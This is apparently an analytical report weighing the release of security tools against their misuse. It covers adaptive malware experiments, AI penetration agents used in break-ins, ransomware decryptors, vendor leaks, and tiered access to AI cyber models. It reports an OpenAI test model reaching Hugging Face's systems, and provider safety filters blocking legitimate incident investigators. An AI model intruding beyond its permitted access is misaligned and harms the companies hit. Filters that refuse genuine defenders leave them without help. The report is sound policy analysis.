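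Part of the risk was specific to Grover. The University of Washington's *Grover* (2019) explains that strong detectors of machine-written text are also strong generators of it, so publishing this detector meant publishing a tool for writing fake news. A malware classifier cannot write malware, but attackers could still use one to pick out malware that escapes detection, much as Scan4you's customers did with antivirus products.

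### Whetstones

In most of these experiments, one side makes a move and the other responds at most once. In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) ran several rounds, with both sides changing between them. Luo built adaptive malware, which alters its behaviour in response to defences, and a behavioural detector, which learns what is normal on a computer and flags departures from it. Luo tested them against each other on virtual computers with no connection to any other network. The defence shut down the malware it found, and Luo used how long each variant survived to help decide what to try next.

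Luo first ran the malware against four existing products at once, and none of them (Microsoft Defender, Falco, Wazuh and Suricata) detected it. Suricata was using 52,151 public rules. The test was easier for the malware because Luo had switched off Defender's cloud analysis and given Falco only 25 rules. The malware had also trained in an environment that used real Falco rules, which anyone can download. This slightly supports the worry that attackers will practise against public rules, but the other three products missed the malware too.

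| Round | Defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary detection rules | All 12 combinations of variant and defence level survived, with no alerts |
| 2 | Regular patrols and full sweeps | None of nine variants survived |
| 3 | The same, with the sweep delayed | None of eight variants survived |
| 4 | Patrols every 90 seconds and one sweep, over ten minutes | One of eight variants survived all three runs undetected |

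Another variant in the fourth round survived two runs out of three, and the other six always died.

Luo's main result is that the detector caught the original malware at a rate of 93%, with false alarms on 3.84% of harmless events after adjustment to a new machine. Across all the test data, it flagged about 25% of harmless events. Even at the lower rate, a network that logs a million harmless events a day would produce 38,400 false alarms daily. On recorded attacks from a US defence research programme, detection ranged from 23% to 87% across six computers and was lowest where the intruders behaved most like ordinary users.

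Luo published the whole defensive side, including the detector's code and models, but only the malware's general design and statistics about its behaviour. Luo is also releasing the program that generates variants, with the harmful parts removed instead of switched off so that nobody can turn them back on.

The first reason for this policy, Luo argues, is that an attacker can evade a rule with almost no effort, while evading the behavioural detector means looking normal in eight respects at once. On this view, publishing the detector helps defenders much more than attackers. The fourth round gives some evidence against this argument. The surviving variant completed 10 tasks, compared with 13 for the unmodified malware, a fairly small loss for going undetected. However, it had survived only ten minutes and one sweep, and Luo planned to test it against several sweeps.

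Luo stresses that blind selection, not a human designer, found the winning combination, but Luo designed both the attack and the defence. Before the fourth round, Luo allowed two features of the malware to vary, and these matched weaknesses that the analysis of the detector had already predicted. A criminal would have to work out the weaknesses from the published material, which would be harder than starting with Luo's knowledge but easier than starting with nothing.

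Luo's second argument is that attackers learn slowly, because each trial takes place on a live system and risks discovery, while defenders can learn from huge stores of old records. Luo puts the defenders' advantage at 10,000 to 100,000 times. Publishing the detector undermines this argument, because an attacker can install a copy and practise in private. The malware in the experiment learned only from live encounters, so the results do not show how it would have done with a copy.

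The attacker would still lack the detector's adjustment to the target's own machines. That adjustment may be valuable, since a version trained only on web servers wrongly flagged 14% to 19% of harmless events on other kinds of computer. As with AMIDES, an attacker's copy would be a rough guide to any particular network.

The case for withholding the malware is stronger. Four products had missed it, so a complete release would have given criminals a working tool. Withholding it means outsiders cannot repeat the test behind the 93% figure with the same malware, but they can check the false alarms and run the detector against their own attacks.

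### Whether real attackers behave this way

Attackers in experiments try to beat the defence however much effort it takes. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network detectors, cites earlier researchers who found no concrete evidence that any real intruder had used the mathematical methods common in full-knowledge experiments. It argues that the most practical attacks are simple and require no knowledge of the model.

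*One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested ways of disguising malicious software packages (packages are ready-made components that programmers download from public libraries). It found that real malicious packages made only limited use of these disguises. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed collections of "real-world" attacks on machine learning and found that academics had staged some of them without malice.

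Successful evasion leaves little evidence, so a lack of known cases is only a weak sign that it is rare. Scan4you and AVCheck show that criminals do test their malware when testing is cheap. Experiments in which attackers see only a tool's verdicts, and the simple bypasses that Uetz and colleagues found for Sigma rules, are therefore better guides to ordinary crime than experiments in which attackers know the defence fully. Full-knowledge experiments may matter more for state hackers with time to spend on one target.

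Experimenters also decide when the defence updates. In *More Is Never Less*, the detector retrains every month for two and a half years, a schedule that many real organisations may not keep. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that models that keep changing are especially hard to attack, and Luo similarly recommends frequent small updates so that attackers' knowledge goes out of date. *More Is Never Less* cautions that each retraining may also change how well the detector withstands attack, so an update could fix one weakness and introduce another.

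None of these experiments measured how many organisations gain protection from a published tool, but the Sigma results can be used to estimate roughly how many more would need to use the rules for publication to stop as many attacks as before. If every attacker studied the rules, nobody repaired them, and each partial bypass was a complete failure, the rules would keep 56% of their original effect, and publication would have to multiply the number of organisations using them by about 1.8. If the 51 unconfirmed cases also failed, the multiple would be 2.6. If only a quarter of attackers studied the rules, and the unconfirmed cases held, it would be 1.1. Uetz and colleagues wrote that, in their professional experience, many organisations use Sigma, but they did not estimate how many would have had comparable rules without it.

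## Case reports of misuse, leaks and defenders refused help

Experiments measure what attackers could gain from a defensive tool, while incident reports record what some attackers did gain and sometimes what defenders lost because they could not use a tool when they needed it. But a single incident seldom shows what the attackers would have done without the tool.

### CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI is an automated penetration testing platform in which an AI model plans the work and runs more than 100 existing security tools. A developer in China published it in late 2025, and Team Cymru judged in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* that the developer had some ties to the Chinese government.

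Attackers had CyberStrikeAI within months of its release. According to SC Media UK's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks*, Team Cymru saw the platform running at 21 internet addresses between 20 January and 26 February 2026. One of them had communicated with Fortinet firewalls hacked in a campaign against hundreds of such devices worldwide, which ties at least one user to real break-ins. The other 20 may have belonged to attackers too, or to security staff testing their own networks.

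ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, announced on 30 September that it had bought the platform. Veloso (2026) reported in *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push* that the company promised to keep the open version available alongside a new business edition. ThreatBook also said that people had deployed the platform in more than 2,300 networks, a figure that does not separate security teams from intruders. On 26 November, it ended the open version with immediate effect because attackers worldwide were increasingly using tools of this kind, including its own. Only verified businesses can get the closed edition that replaced it.

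By then people had made more than 1,300 forks, which are copies of a project that anyone can alter and republish. Some were still online after the withdrawal, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). ThreatBook warned users that these copies might not be safe. The warning is reasonable, since a stranger can hide malicious code in a fork, but it also steers honest users towards ThreatBook's paid product. An attacker who already had a copy lost only the maker's future updates.

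### The Italian and Swiss warnings

Two governments issued warnings about such tools in the same week as the withdrawal. Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026) reported that CSIRT Italia, the incident response team of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, had described AI agents that could compromise many systems in a few hours. The team also said the agents let attackers, "even those with little structure", get results that used to require skilled people. These attackers fit Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" because they can use a tool they could not have built. Andrea Quacivi, the agency's director, urged chief executives to deal with their outdated and vulnerable systems at once, according to Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026).

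Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its first confirmed cases on 24 November. NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* describes agents that search for weaknesses, choose tools, evaluate the results and plan the next step. All the attacks the centre then knew of had succeeded, but two days later its head, Florian Schütz, counted five attacks, four of them successful, according to EconoTimes' *Switzerland Confirms Five AI-Agent Attacks, Four Successful Breaches* (2026). Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded. None caused significant disruption.

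The true success rate is probably much lower than four out of five, because organisations are more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The centre did not say which tool each attacker used. It named CyberStrikeAI and another open framework, ARTEX, as examples of agents whose number on the internet had almost doubled since October.

The Swiss cases are better evidence about how these attacks work. The agents used guessable passwords and already known flaws. A person could have done the same by hand, but much more slowly. Schütz said that an agent "cannot get into a system" without a flaw (Constantin 2026, *Swiss cyber chief*). The NCSC therefore asked organisations to install critical updates for internet-facing systems within 24 hours. That target is demanding, since even Firefox's automatic updates took days to reach most users.

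If attackers are mostly exploiting known weaknesses faster, publishing patches and warnings is still useful, but defenders have less time to act on them, which is the main harm the tools add. It is harder to say how much harm CyberStrikeAI added by itself. The Italian and Swiss agencies were concerned with a group of similar open tools, including ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI, and an attacker who could not get one could have used another.

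### What withdrawing a tool achieved

The developer of ARTEX removed it from GitHub, the code-hosting site, on 8 October 2026 and said it would no longer be open source. Security companies had already linked it to intrusions that served the interests of governments. Researchers later counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels that were publicly visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Fewer than ten new panels appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the removal.

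The researchers counted internet addresses, so a panel that moved to another server appears twice. Many panels belonged to researchers and to security staff who test their own organisations. The median panel stayed online for eight days, which suggests that a lot of people were trying out the tool. The figures don't show that the removal caused the growth, since the news coverage would probably have attracted users anyway, but the growth continued despite the removal. Somebody posted an English translation the same day, and by 24 November that version alone had more than 6,900 forks.

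The evidence is thinner for an earlier case, HexStrike AI. Its developer published it in 2025 to connect AI models to more than 150 security tools. That September, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing its use against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix network equipment, and that some claimed to have succeeded. These posts show interest in the tool but are weak evidence of break-ins, because criminals exaggerate to impress one another or to sell things. Still, the discussion began within days of the disclosure, before many organisations had installed the patch.

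All of these tools could carry out attacks from the day their developers published them, so these cases provide evidence about agents that find and exploit weaknesses but almost no evidence about detection rules. The benefits are also missing from the record, because a company that used CyberStrikeAI to find and close a hole before anyone exploited it had no reason to tell a government agency.

The Swiss centre publishes its general advice but shares its technical indicators for recognising these agents only with operators of critical infrastructure. Judging by the evidence from threat feeds, the indicators will probably not stay useful for long. According to the Hacker News article, published lists for ARTEX also fall behind as operators change addresses and copies multiply, but they are still worth checking against old records.

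### DarkSide and the free decryptor

A decryptor is a program that unlocks a ransomware victim's files without payment to the attackers. It usually depends on a mistake in the ransomware that the criminals don't know about. Disclosing the mistake prompts them to fix it, as it would a software vendor, but here the fix harms the public.

DarkSide was a gang that supplied ransomware to partners for a share of the proceeds. While setting up this arrangement in late 2020, it introduced an error that gave some victims the same digital keys, so a key from one could unlock another's files. According to ProPublica's *The Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Hackers Had a Secret Weapon* (2021), the error was noticed in December by Fabian Wosar, of the security company Emsisoft, and Michael Gillespie, both members of a volunteer group called the Ransomware Hunting Team. They began discreetly looking for victims,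 partly by asking firms that investigate break-ins to send them DarkSide cases.

On 11 January 2021, *Darkside Ransomware Decryption Tool* (2021), from the antivirus company Bitdefender, announced a free decryptor that anyone could download. Bitdefender said it had not known of other researchers' work. The next day the DarkSide gang thanked Bitdefender for its help and said it had fixed the error, which it said had affected up to 40% of its keys.

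In May 2021 DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carried 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down and paid a ransom of $4.4 million, most of which the US government later recovered. ProPublica suggested that without Bitdefender's announcement Colonial might have restored its systems with the volunteers' unadvertised tool. That is possible, but only if the flaw had stayed unnoticed for four more months, Colonial's attackers had used one of the repeated keys, and Colonial had found the volunteers before it paid. Wosar and Gillespie accepted that the gang might soon have realised its mistake, for instance by reading the emails of victims the two had helped.

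Bogdan Botezatu, Bitdefender's director of threat research, defended the decision. He argued that most victims don't know anyone in the groups that fight ransomware and will find a tool only through the news or a simple search. He also thought that criminals would learn of a secret decryptor anyway by posing as victims. Wosar replied that this underestimates modern gangs, which can employ people skilled enough to take apart a published decryptor and learn within a day why it works. Ten years earlier, criminals who locked home computers for a few hundred dollars often could not work out how defenders had beaten them.

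Both men worked for companies that sell security products. Wosar also complained that Bitdefender's tool damaged files when he tested it. Bitdefender answered that it had tested the tool exhaustively.

### Counting the victims

Bitdefender gave free technical support to more than a dozen DarkSide victims and believed that many others had used its decryptor without help. When the decryptor was released, SecurityWeek reported in *Decryptor Released for Ransomware That Allegedly Helped Cybercriminals Make Millions* that many earlier victims had probably already restored their files or paid the ransom.

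In June 2021 the FBI's deputy director said that investigators had found more than 90 DarkSide victims (Fortune, 2021). The gang had operated for about nine months, so that is about ten victims a month. If 40% of them had repeated keys, a decryptor could have helped about four new victims a month. By this rough calculation, the volunteers' quiet method would have taken three months to match Bitdefender's dozen if it had reached all of those victims, and six months if it had reached half. DarkSide shut down four months after Bitdefender released its tool.

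On these figures, it isn't clear that secrecy would have helped more victims. But the FBI's count was probably incomplete, and DarkSide said that the New Year holidays were its quietest period, so more of the attacks may have come later. If there were 20 victims a month and the quiet method reached half of the eligible ones, it would have helped 16 in the four months, more than the dozen that Bitdefender was sure of. Each victim had a lot at stake. A lawyer who advised ten companies that DarkSide had attacked said that seven of them paid between $1.25 million and $6 million. But a decryptor would not have solved their whole problem, because the gang also stole data and threatened to publish it.

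In July 2021 a gang called BlackMatter appeared, using software almost identical to DarkSide's. The gang then made a new mistake, and this time no other company announced it. Emsisoft's *Hitting the BlackMatter gang where it hurts*, which Wosar wrote that October, explains that the company told only police forces, national response teams and trusted partners about the mistake, and they referred victims to it. Emsisoft said it had helped numerous victims avoid tens of millions of dollars in demands.

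The quiet method failed in other ways. In September somebody leaked a BlackMatter ransom note containing the private link that let a victim negotiate with the gang. People on Twitter used the link to insult the criminals, who then locked down the site. Emsisoft had been using the site to find victims and no longer could, so some companies may have paid when they didn't need to. Soon afterwards the gang released an update that fixed the flaw.

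| Gang | How defenders shared the remedy | When the flaw closed | Help on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoDefense, 2014 | Quietly, through support forums and volunteers | Within 24 hours of a rival company's blog post | At least 350 computers |
| DarkSide, 2020–21 | Quietly for a month, then publicly | The day after publication | More than a dozen victims supported by Bitdefender |
| BlackMatter, 2021 | Quietly, through police and trusted partners | After about two months at most, without publication | "Numerous" victims |

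Wosar was again helping victims in private, this time those of CryptoDefense, when the antivirus company Symantec described the criminals' mistake on its blog. The gang fixed the mistake and released a new version called CryptoWall, which made $325 million. Nobody knows how much of that money depended on the blog post, because the developer had already begun to suspect that somebody was unlocking his victims' files.

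In two of these cases, the gangs fixed the flaw within a day of publication, while the BlackMatter flaw lasted for weeks. Three cases are few, but the mechanism is simple. One gang controls the ransomware and can send a corrected version to all its partners at once, so there is almost no patch gap. A decryptor therefore loses its value soon after attackers read it, like many detection rules but unlike a patch.

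Once the gang has fixed the flaw, however, secrecy no longer helps. Emsisoft then announced a decryptor for files BlackMatter had locked between mid-July and late September 2021, according to The Record's *Decrypter announced for past BlackMatter ransomware victims*. Publishing only after the flaw is fixed seems the best policy for gangs that attack a few large companies, since these victims usually call in the police or a specialist firm. Botezatu's argument is stronger for ransomware that hits thousands of home computers, because those victims are hard to reach in private.

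### Leaks from Microsoft's early-warning programme

Sharing a defence only within a trusted group avoids both of these problems if the group is large enough to protect many people and its members keep the secret. Microsoft has tried this since 2008 through its Active Protections Program. Security companies that join receive technical details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases the patches, so they can have detection rules ready for customers the same day. They sign an agreement not to pass the material on.

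In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature. Within days, code that could crash unpatched machines appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had reported the flaw, recognised his own test data in it. In May Microsoft announced that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a member of its programme for sharing vulnerability details with security companies, had breached its non-disclosure agreement and been expelled. Microsoft did not say in the announcement who had passed the material on or whether they meant to help attackers.

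The 2025 leak is only suspected. In July of that year, attackers broke into hundreds of servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to hackers linked to the Chinese state and traced the first attempts to 7 July, a day before it released its first patches, which were incomplete. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, pointed out that members of the programme had received details from late June onwards, and thought a leak was the most likely explanation. Bloomberg then reported that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak.

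Nobody could have learned of the flaws on 7 July by studying a patch released on 8 July, but the attackers could have stolen the details from somewhere else or found the flaws independently. Researchers had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a public hacking contest in May, so others knew there was something to find, and the rediscovery studies suggest that different people often find the same flaw at around the same time. There were similar suspicions after attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021.

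In August 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it had stopped giving sample attack code to member companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. Those companies would instead receive a written description at the same time as the patch. At the time, Microsoft had not publicly identified any leak in the SharePoint case, so the restriction is evidence only that Microsoft was concerned about a leak.

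By then the programme had run through about 200 monthly rounds of patches, with one proven leak. That is a good record if most leaks come to light, but the 2012 leak became known only because the code appeared on a public website and its author recognised it. A member that quietly passed details to an intelligence service would leave no such trace. The new restriction also makes customers of the affected companies wait longer for protection on the day of a patch.

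### Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike

A company can also lose control of a product it licenses. Security teams use Cobalt Strike, a commercial program, to imitate an intruder inside their own networks. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers, but criminals have used pirated copies for years. Microsoft linked such copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

Unlike the developer of ARTEX, Fortra had legal grounds to act, because every pirated copy broke its licence. On 31 March 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share security information, obtained a US court order that let them disrupt servers running the copies. In June 2024 police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to service providers, who had shut down 593 of them by the end of the week. Fortra said in March 2025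 that the number of unauthorised copies it could observe had fallen by 80% in two years.

This is the best evidence in these cases that people can reduce the misuse of a tool after it has spread. It took several organisations years of continuing work against the servers where criminals were running the program. Removing the original source code, as the developer of ARTEX did, is much easier but does not affect copies already running. The fall also measures piracy, not crime, since some intruders moved to free alternatives that they can still use to attack hospitals.

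### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

Attackers gained something in each of these cases. The opposite complaint, that restrictions leave defenders without help, became prominent after a model under test at OpenAI reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew where the intruder had come from, describes what happened to the people who investigated.

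Hugging Face's team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI to help work out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading models through commercial services. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on its own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the passwords and access keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. No stolen credentials or attack data left the company's systems.

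Some later retellings made the refusals sound more dangerous than they were. Brian Williamson, a consultant whose clients have included technology companies, wrote in a journal of the Center for European Policy Analysis that the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, "succeeded in defusing the danger". In Hugging Face's own account, a separate AI system that sorts security alerts had already raised the alarm, and GLM-5.2 was used to analyse the log. OpenAI (2026) also credited Hugging Face's staff and agents with detecting and stopping the activity. The refusals obstructed the investigation, but there is no sign that they let the intruder stay longer.

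*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) brought the story to a wide audience, and Platformer counted NVIDIA's alliance for open tools among the results. Security officers drew different lessons in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security stressed that the attacking agent had no usage restrictions while the defenders ran into the filters. Diana Kelley of Noma Security objected less to the filters than to the lack of a verified way for genuine investigators to get past them.

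Barr's description fits this intrusion, but the conditions were unusual because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals for the test and left its production filters off. A criminal who rents a commercial model would normally face the same filters that stopped Hugging Face, although one who runs an open-weight model would not. The case shows that attackers can avoid restrictions that defenders face, but not that most criminals do.

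Kelley's complaint also needs some qualification. OpenAI was already running Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that reduces refusals for vetted defenders, but it added Hugging Face only after the break-in. A company in an emergency has little time to apply. Hugging Face recommended that defenders choose and check a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. Enrolling in an access programme in advance would also address the refusals, but the attack data would still go to an outside company.

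Hugging Face can follow the advice to keep a model ready more easily than most organisations can. Its business is hosting open models, it has the hardware to run them, and it benefits when others adopt them. One reader commenting on the post asked whether an organisation with few computers could do anything useful with a smaller model. Another replied that four desktop AI machines would be enough for GLM-5.2. Nobody in the discussion offered a test, and a clinic without security staff would still need someone to interpret the results.

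Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". That caution is justified because an investigator blocked by a filter may write about it, as Hugging Face did, but a blocked intruder will not. Judging whether the filters do more good than harm would require knowing how many requests of each kind they stop, and only the providers have those records.

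## Restricted and open release of AI defence tools since 2025

### Differential access and the adaptation buffer

A provider whose filters block both investigators and intruders can relax those filters for customers it has vetted. This is one form of differential access, for which *Asymmetry by Design* describes three options (promote access, manage access or deny by default). Even under deny by default, the strictest option, a developer gives the tool to a few chosen defenders so they can prepare before hostile groups have something similar.

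A developer that judges defenders by how securely they can handle a tool may give more help to a bank with a trained team than to a hospital that can't protect its own passwords, even though the hospital needs it more.

Differential access works only during the adaptation buffer, the period between the first appearance of a risky capability and its wide availability. A developer can decide who uses its own tool during this period, but it can't control when the period ends, because a competitor may release an equivalent tool at any time. The value of restriction therefore depends on how long the buffer lasts and how much defenders fix before it ends.

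### Project Glasswing

Anthropic came close to denial by default with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It did not plan to offer the model to the general public, but gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised these participants up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each on average. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose volunteers would have to deal with many of the model's findings.

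Two flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos Preview help explain the caution. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The other was in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Attackers without such a model would probably not have found these flaws soon. However, Anthropic chose these examples, and they may not be typical of the thousands of flaws it said it had found.

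In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after each had met Anthropic's security requirements. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on a partner's code could affect more than 100 million people in most cases. The first group had by then found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, which would mean the programme had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

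That ratio understates the programme's reach. When Apple or Microsoft uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw in its own product, every customer who installs the update benefits. Restricting a flaw-finding agent is therefore different from restricting a detection rule, which protects only the organisations that run it. Two hundred well-chosen software makers could protect a large share of the world's computers if they patch the flaws they find and people install the patches.

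Anthropic made its largest claim in October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were critical or high in severity. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey. That estimate could be too high, since partners with little to report may have been less likely to answer.

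Outsiders can't check the partners' claim that they found 129,000 flaws in four months. The standard public catalogue gained only 93,450 entries for all the world's software between January and early November. Both figures can be right, because a company need not publish an entry for a flaw it finds and fixes in its own code. But that leaves the programme's largest figure with the least public evidence behind it. The figure counts verified flaws, some of which may still be unpatched.

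### The public ledger

Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are better documented. For each finding, the company publishes a hash of the details on a public ledger. The hash doesn't reveal the details to attackers, and once the company discloses them, anyone can check that they match the hash.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has followed the ledger since it opened in May. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings but put only 7,349 on the ledger, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown of those entries.

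| Status on the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to the maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Garrity called the result "a staggering failure". Between 8 September and 2 November the ledger gained 4,613 findings and 15 fixes.

Anthropic's dashboard, a separate page of totals, gives a better picture for the same day. It listed 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects, of which 629 had a patch. About eight weeks earlier, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 fixes on the ledger, so the dashboard had since gained 208 patches while the ledger gained 15. The ledger may lag partly because Anthropic lists a flaw's identifiers only after its disclosure window has closed. Garrity's search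 supports the higher count, because he found 442 catalogue entries that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes on the ledger.

About 4% of reported flaws have therefore been fixed according to the ledger, and 12% according to the dashboard. Even the higher figure is low after seven months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a flaw as "patched" when a fix has been added to the project's code after the report, so some users of those programs will still be running the old version.

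KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German site about AI, accepted part of Garrity's criticism and rejected part. It pointed out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because fixes that Microsoft or Cisco quietly make in their own products never appear on the ledger. Headlines that treat 217 as the output of the whole programme are therefore wrong, but it is fair to criticise Anthropic for publishing no comparable record for its partners.

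The duplicates are harder to interpret. Garrity had warned that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, and he took the rise in duplicates from two to more than 1,600 as confirmation. If he is right, other people also found close to a quarter of the flaws in the ledger, not far below the third estimated for Samba. But such a sudden jump could also come from a single clean-up of the records, in which Anthropic matched findings that its own scans had logged twice.

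The shortage of fixes starts with too few people to check the findings. In October Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000. It then launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans any open-source project on request and leaves the maintainers to check the results. Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

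Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl, has published the results for his share of the reports. He had rejected 19 of the 34, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess, so he had rejected about three quarters of those he had judged. Anthropic says 94.2% of findings prove genuine. That figure may cover only findings its reviewers had already checked, and curl is one project, but independent checks of this kind are rare.

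When Anthropic (2026) announced a new effort to protect infrastructure and open-source software, it wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

Garrity also questions how dangerous the flaws were, since attackers have exploited only two of the 442 that he traced to Anthropic. At the 1.3% exploitation rate he measured for all flaws, about six would be expected, so the difference could easily be chance. A successful programme would also produce a low number, if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them. The count excludes the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has not yet made public.

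### OpenAI's tiers and the Daybreak commitment

OpenAI began with broader access. In April, its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) described the principle behind Trusted Access for Cyber as broad access that should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". This is what *Asymmetry by Design* calls managed access.

By May the programme had three levels, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 had the standard safeguards. Vetted defenders used the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware, writing detection rules and checking patches. A smaller group working on critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helped with authorised penetration testing. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.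 The company had mainly trained it to refuse less, and paired it with stronger checks on users.

OpenAI's three access levels differed mostly in what users were permitted to do, whereas Anthropic's Glasswing partners had a model that nobody else could use. A leaked OpenAI login would therefore have given an intruder an assistant that refused fewer requests, while a leaked Anthropic login would have given them a more capable one. Both companies require members to protect their accounts against phishing (fake messages and websites that steal logins).

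OpenAI's access scheme is now called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers more sensitive work such as penetration testing. In August OpenAI extended the scheme through security companies and consultancies, including Accenture, IBM, Sophos and Cloudflare. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), these partners can use the models on a customer's behalf, but the customer never gets direct access. An organisation without specialists can therefore benefit from a restricted tool if it contracts with a company that has them.

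In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, to be used over about six months. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. The commitment also includes training, technical help and a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of US public bodies. By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval.

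The billion is a commitment, and its period was only half over by early December. Most of it appears to be use of OpenAI's own models, which may cost the company much less than the stated value. The choice of recipients addresses the complaint that such programmes serve the biggest firms. But a water supplier with one technician gains little from free access to a model unless the training comes with it, so the pilot may matter more than its size suggests.

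### Who has access in December 2026

Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. On 6 October it replaced its single level of reduced safeguards with three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the highest. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most security work to stop criminals misusing them, and the tiers lift the blocks for people it has checked. All three tiers include Mythos models, which only Glasswing's partners could use in the spring. The conditions below come from *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's guide for applicants.

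| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, writing detection rules, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, building attack tools for such tests | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
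| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the highest tier. Applicants need a paid account, and individuals have to show an identity document. Small penetration testing firms without recognised accreditation must have been registered as a business for a year, have two certified testers and provide recent evidence of their work. These requirements are moderate for an established firm but a real obstacle for a new one.

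The tiers differ sharply in what they permit. In a test of 50 security tasks reported by The Hacker News, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 for an ordinary user of Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for a user with Defense Access. They blocked none for a user with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Protection against misuse at that level therefore depends mostly on vetting members and on the security of their accounts. The test measured how well the safeguards stop attacks but did not measure how often they block legitimate work. Anthropic warns that approved members may still be refused permitted tasks.

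An investigator in the same position as Hugging Face in July could now apply for Defense Access and might get an answer in two days, but an intruder may need only hours. Most members must also let the provider keep their data so it can watch for misuse.

OpenAI's newest offering, GPT-6 Cyber, finds flaws and develops fixes. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, directs interested defenders to Daybreak. Governments are also customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a month.

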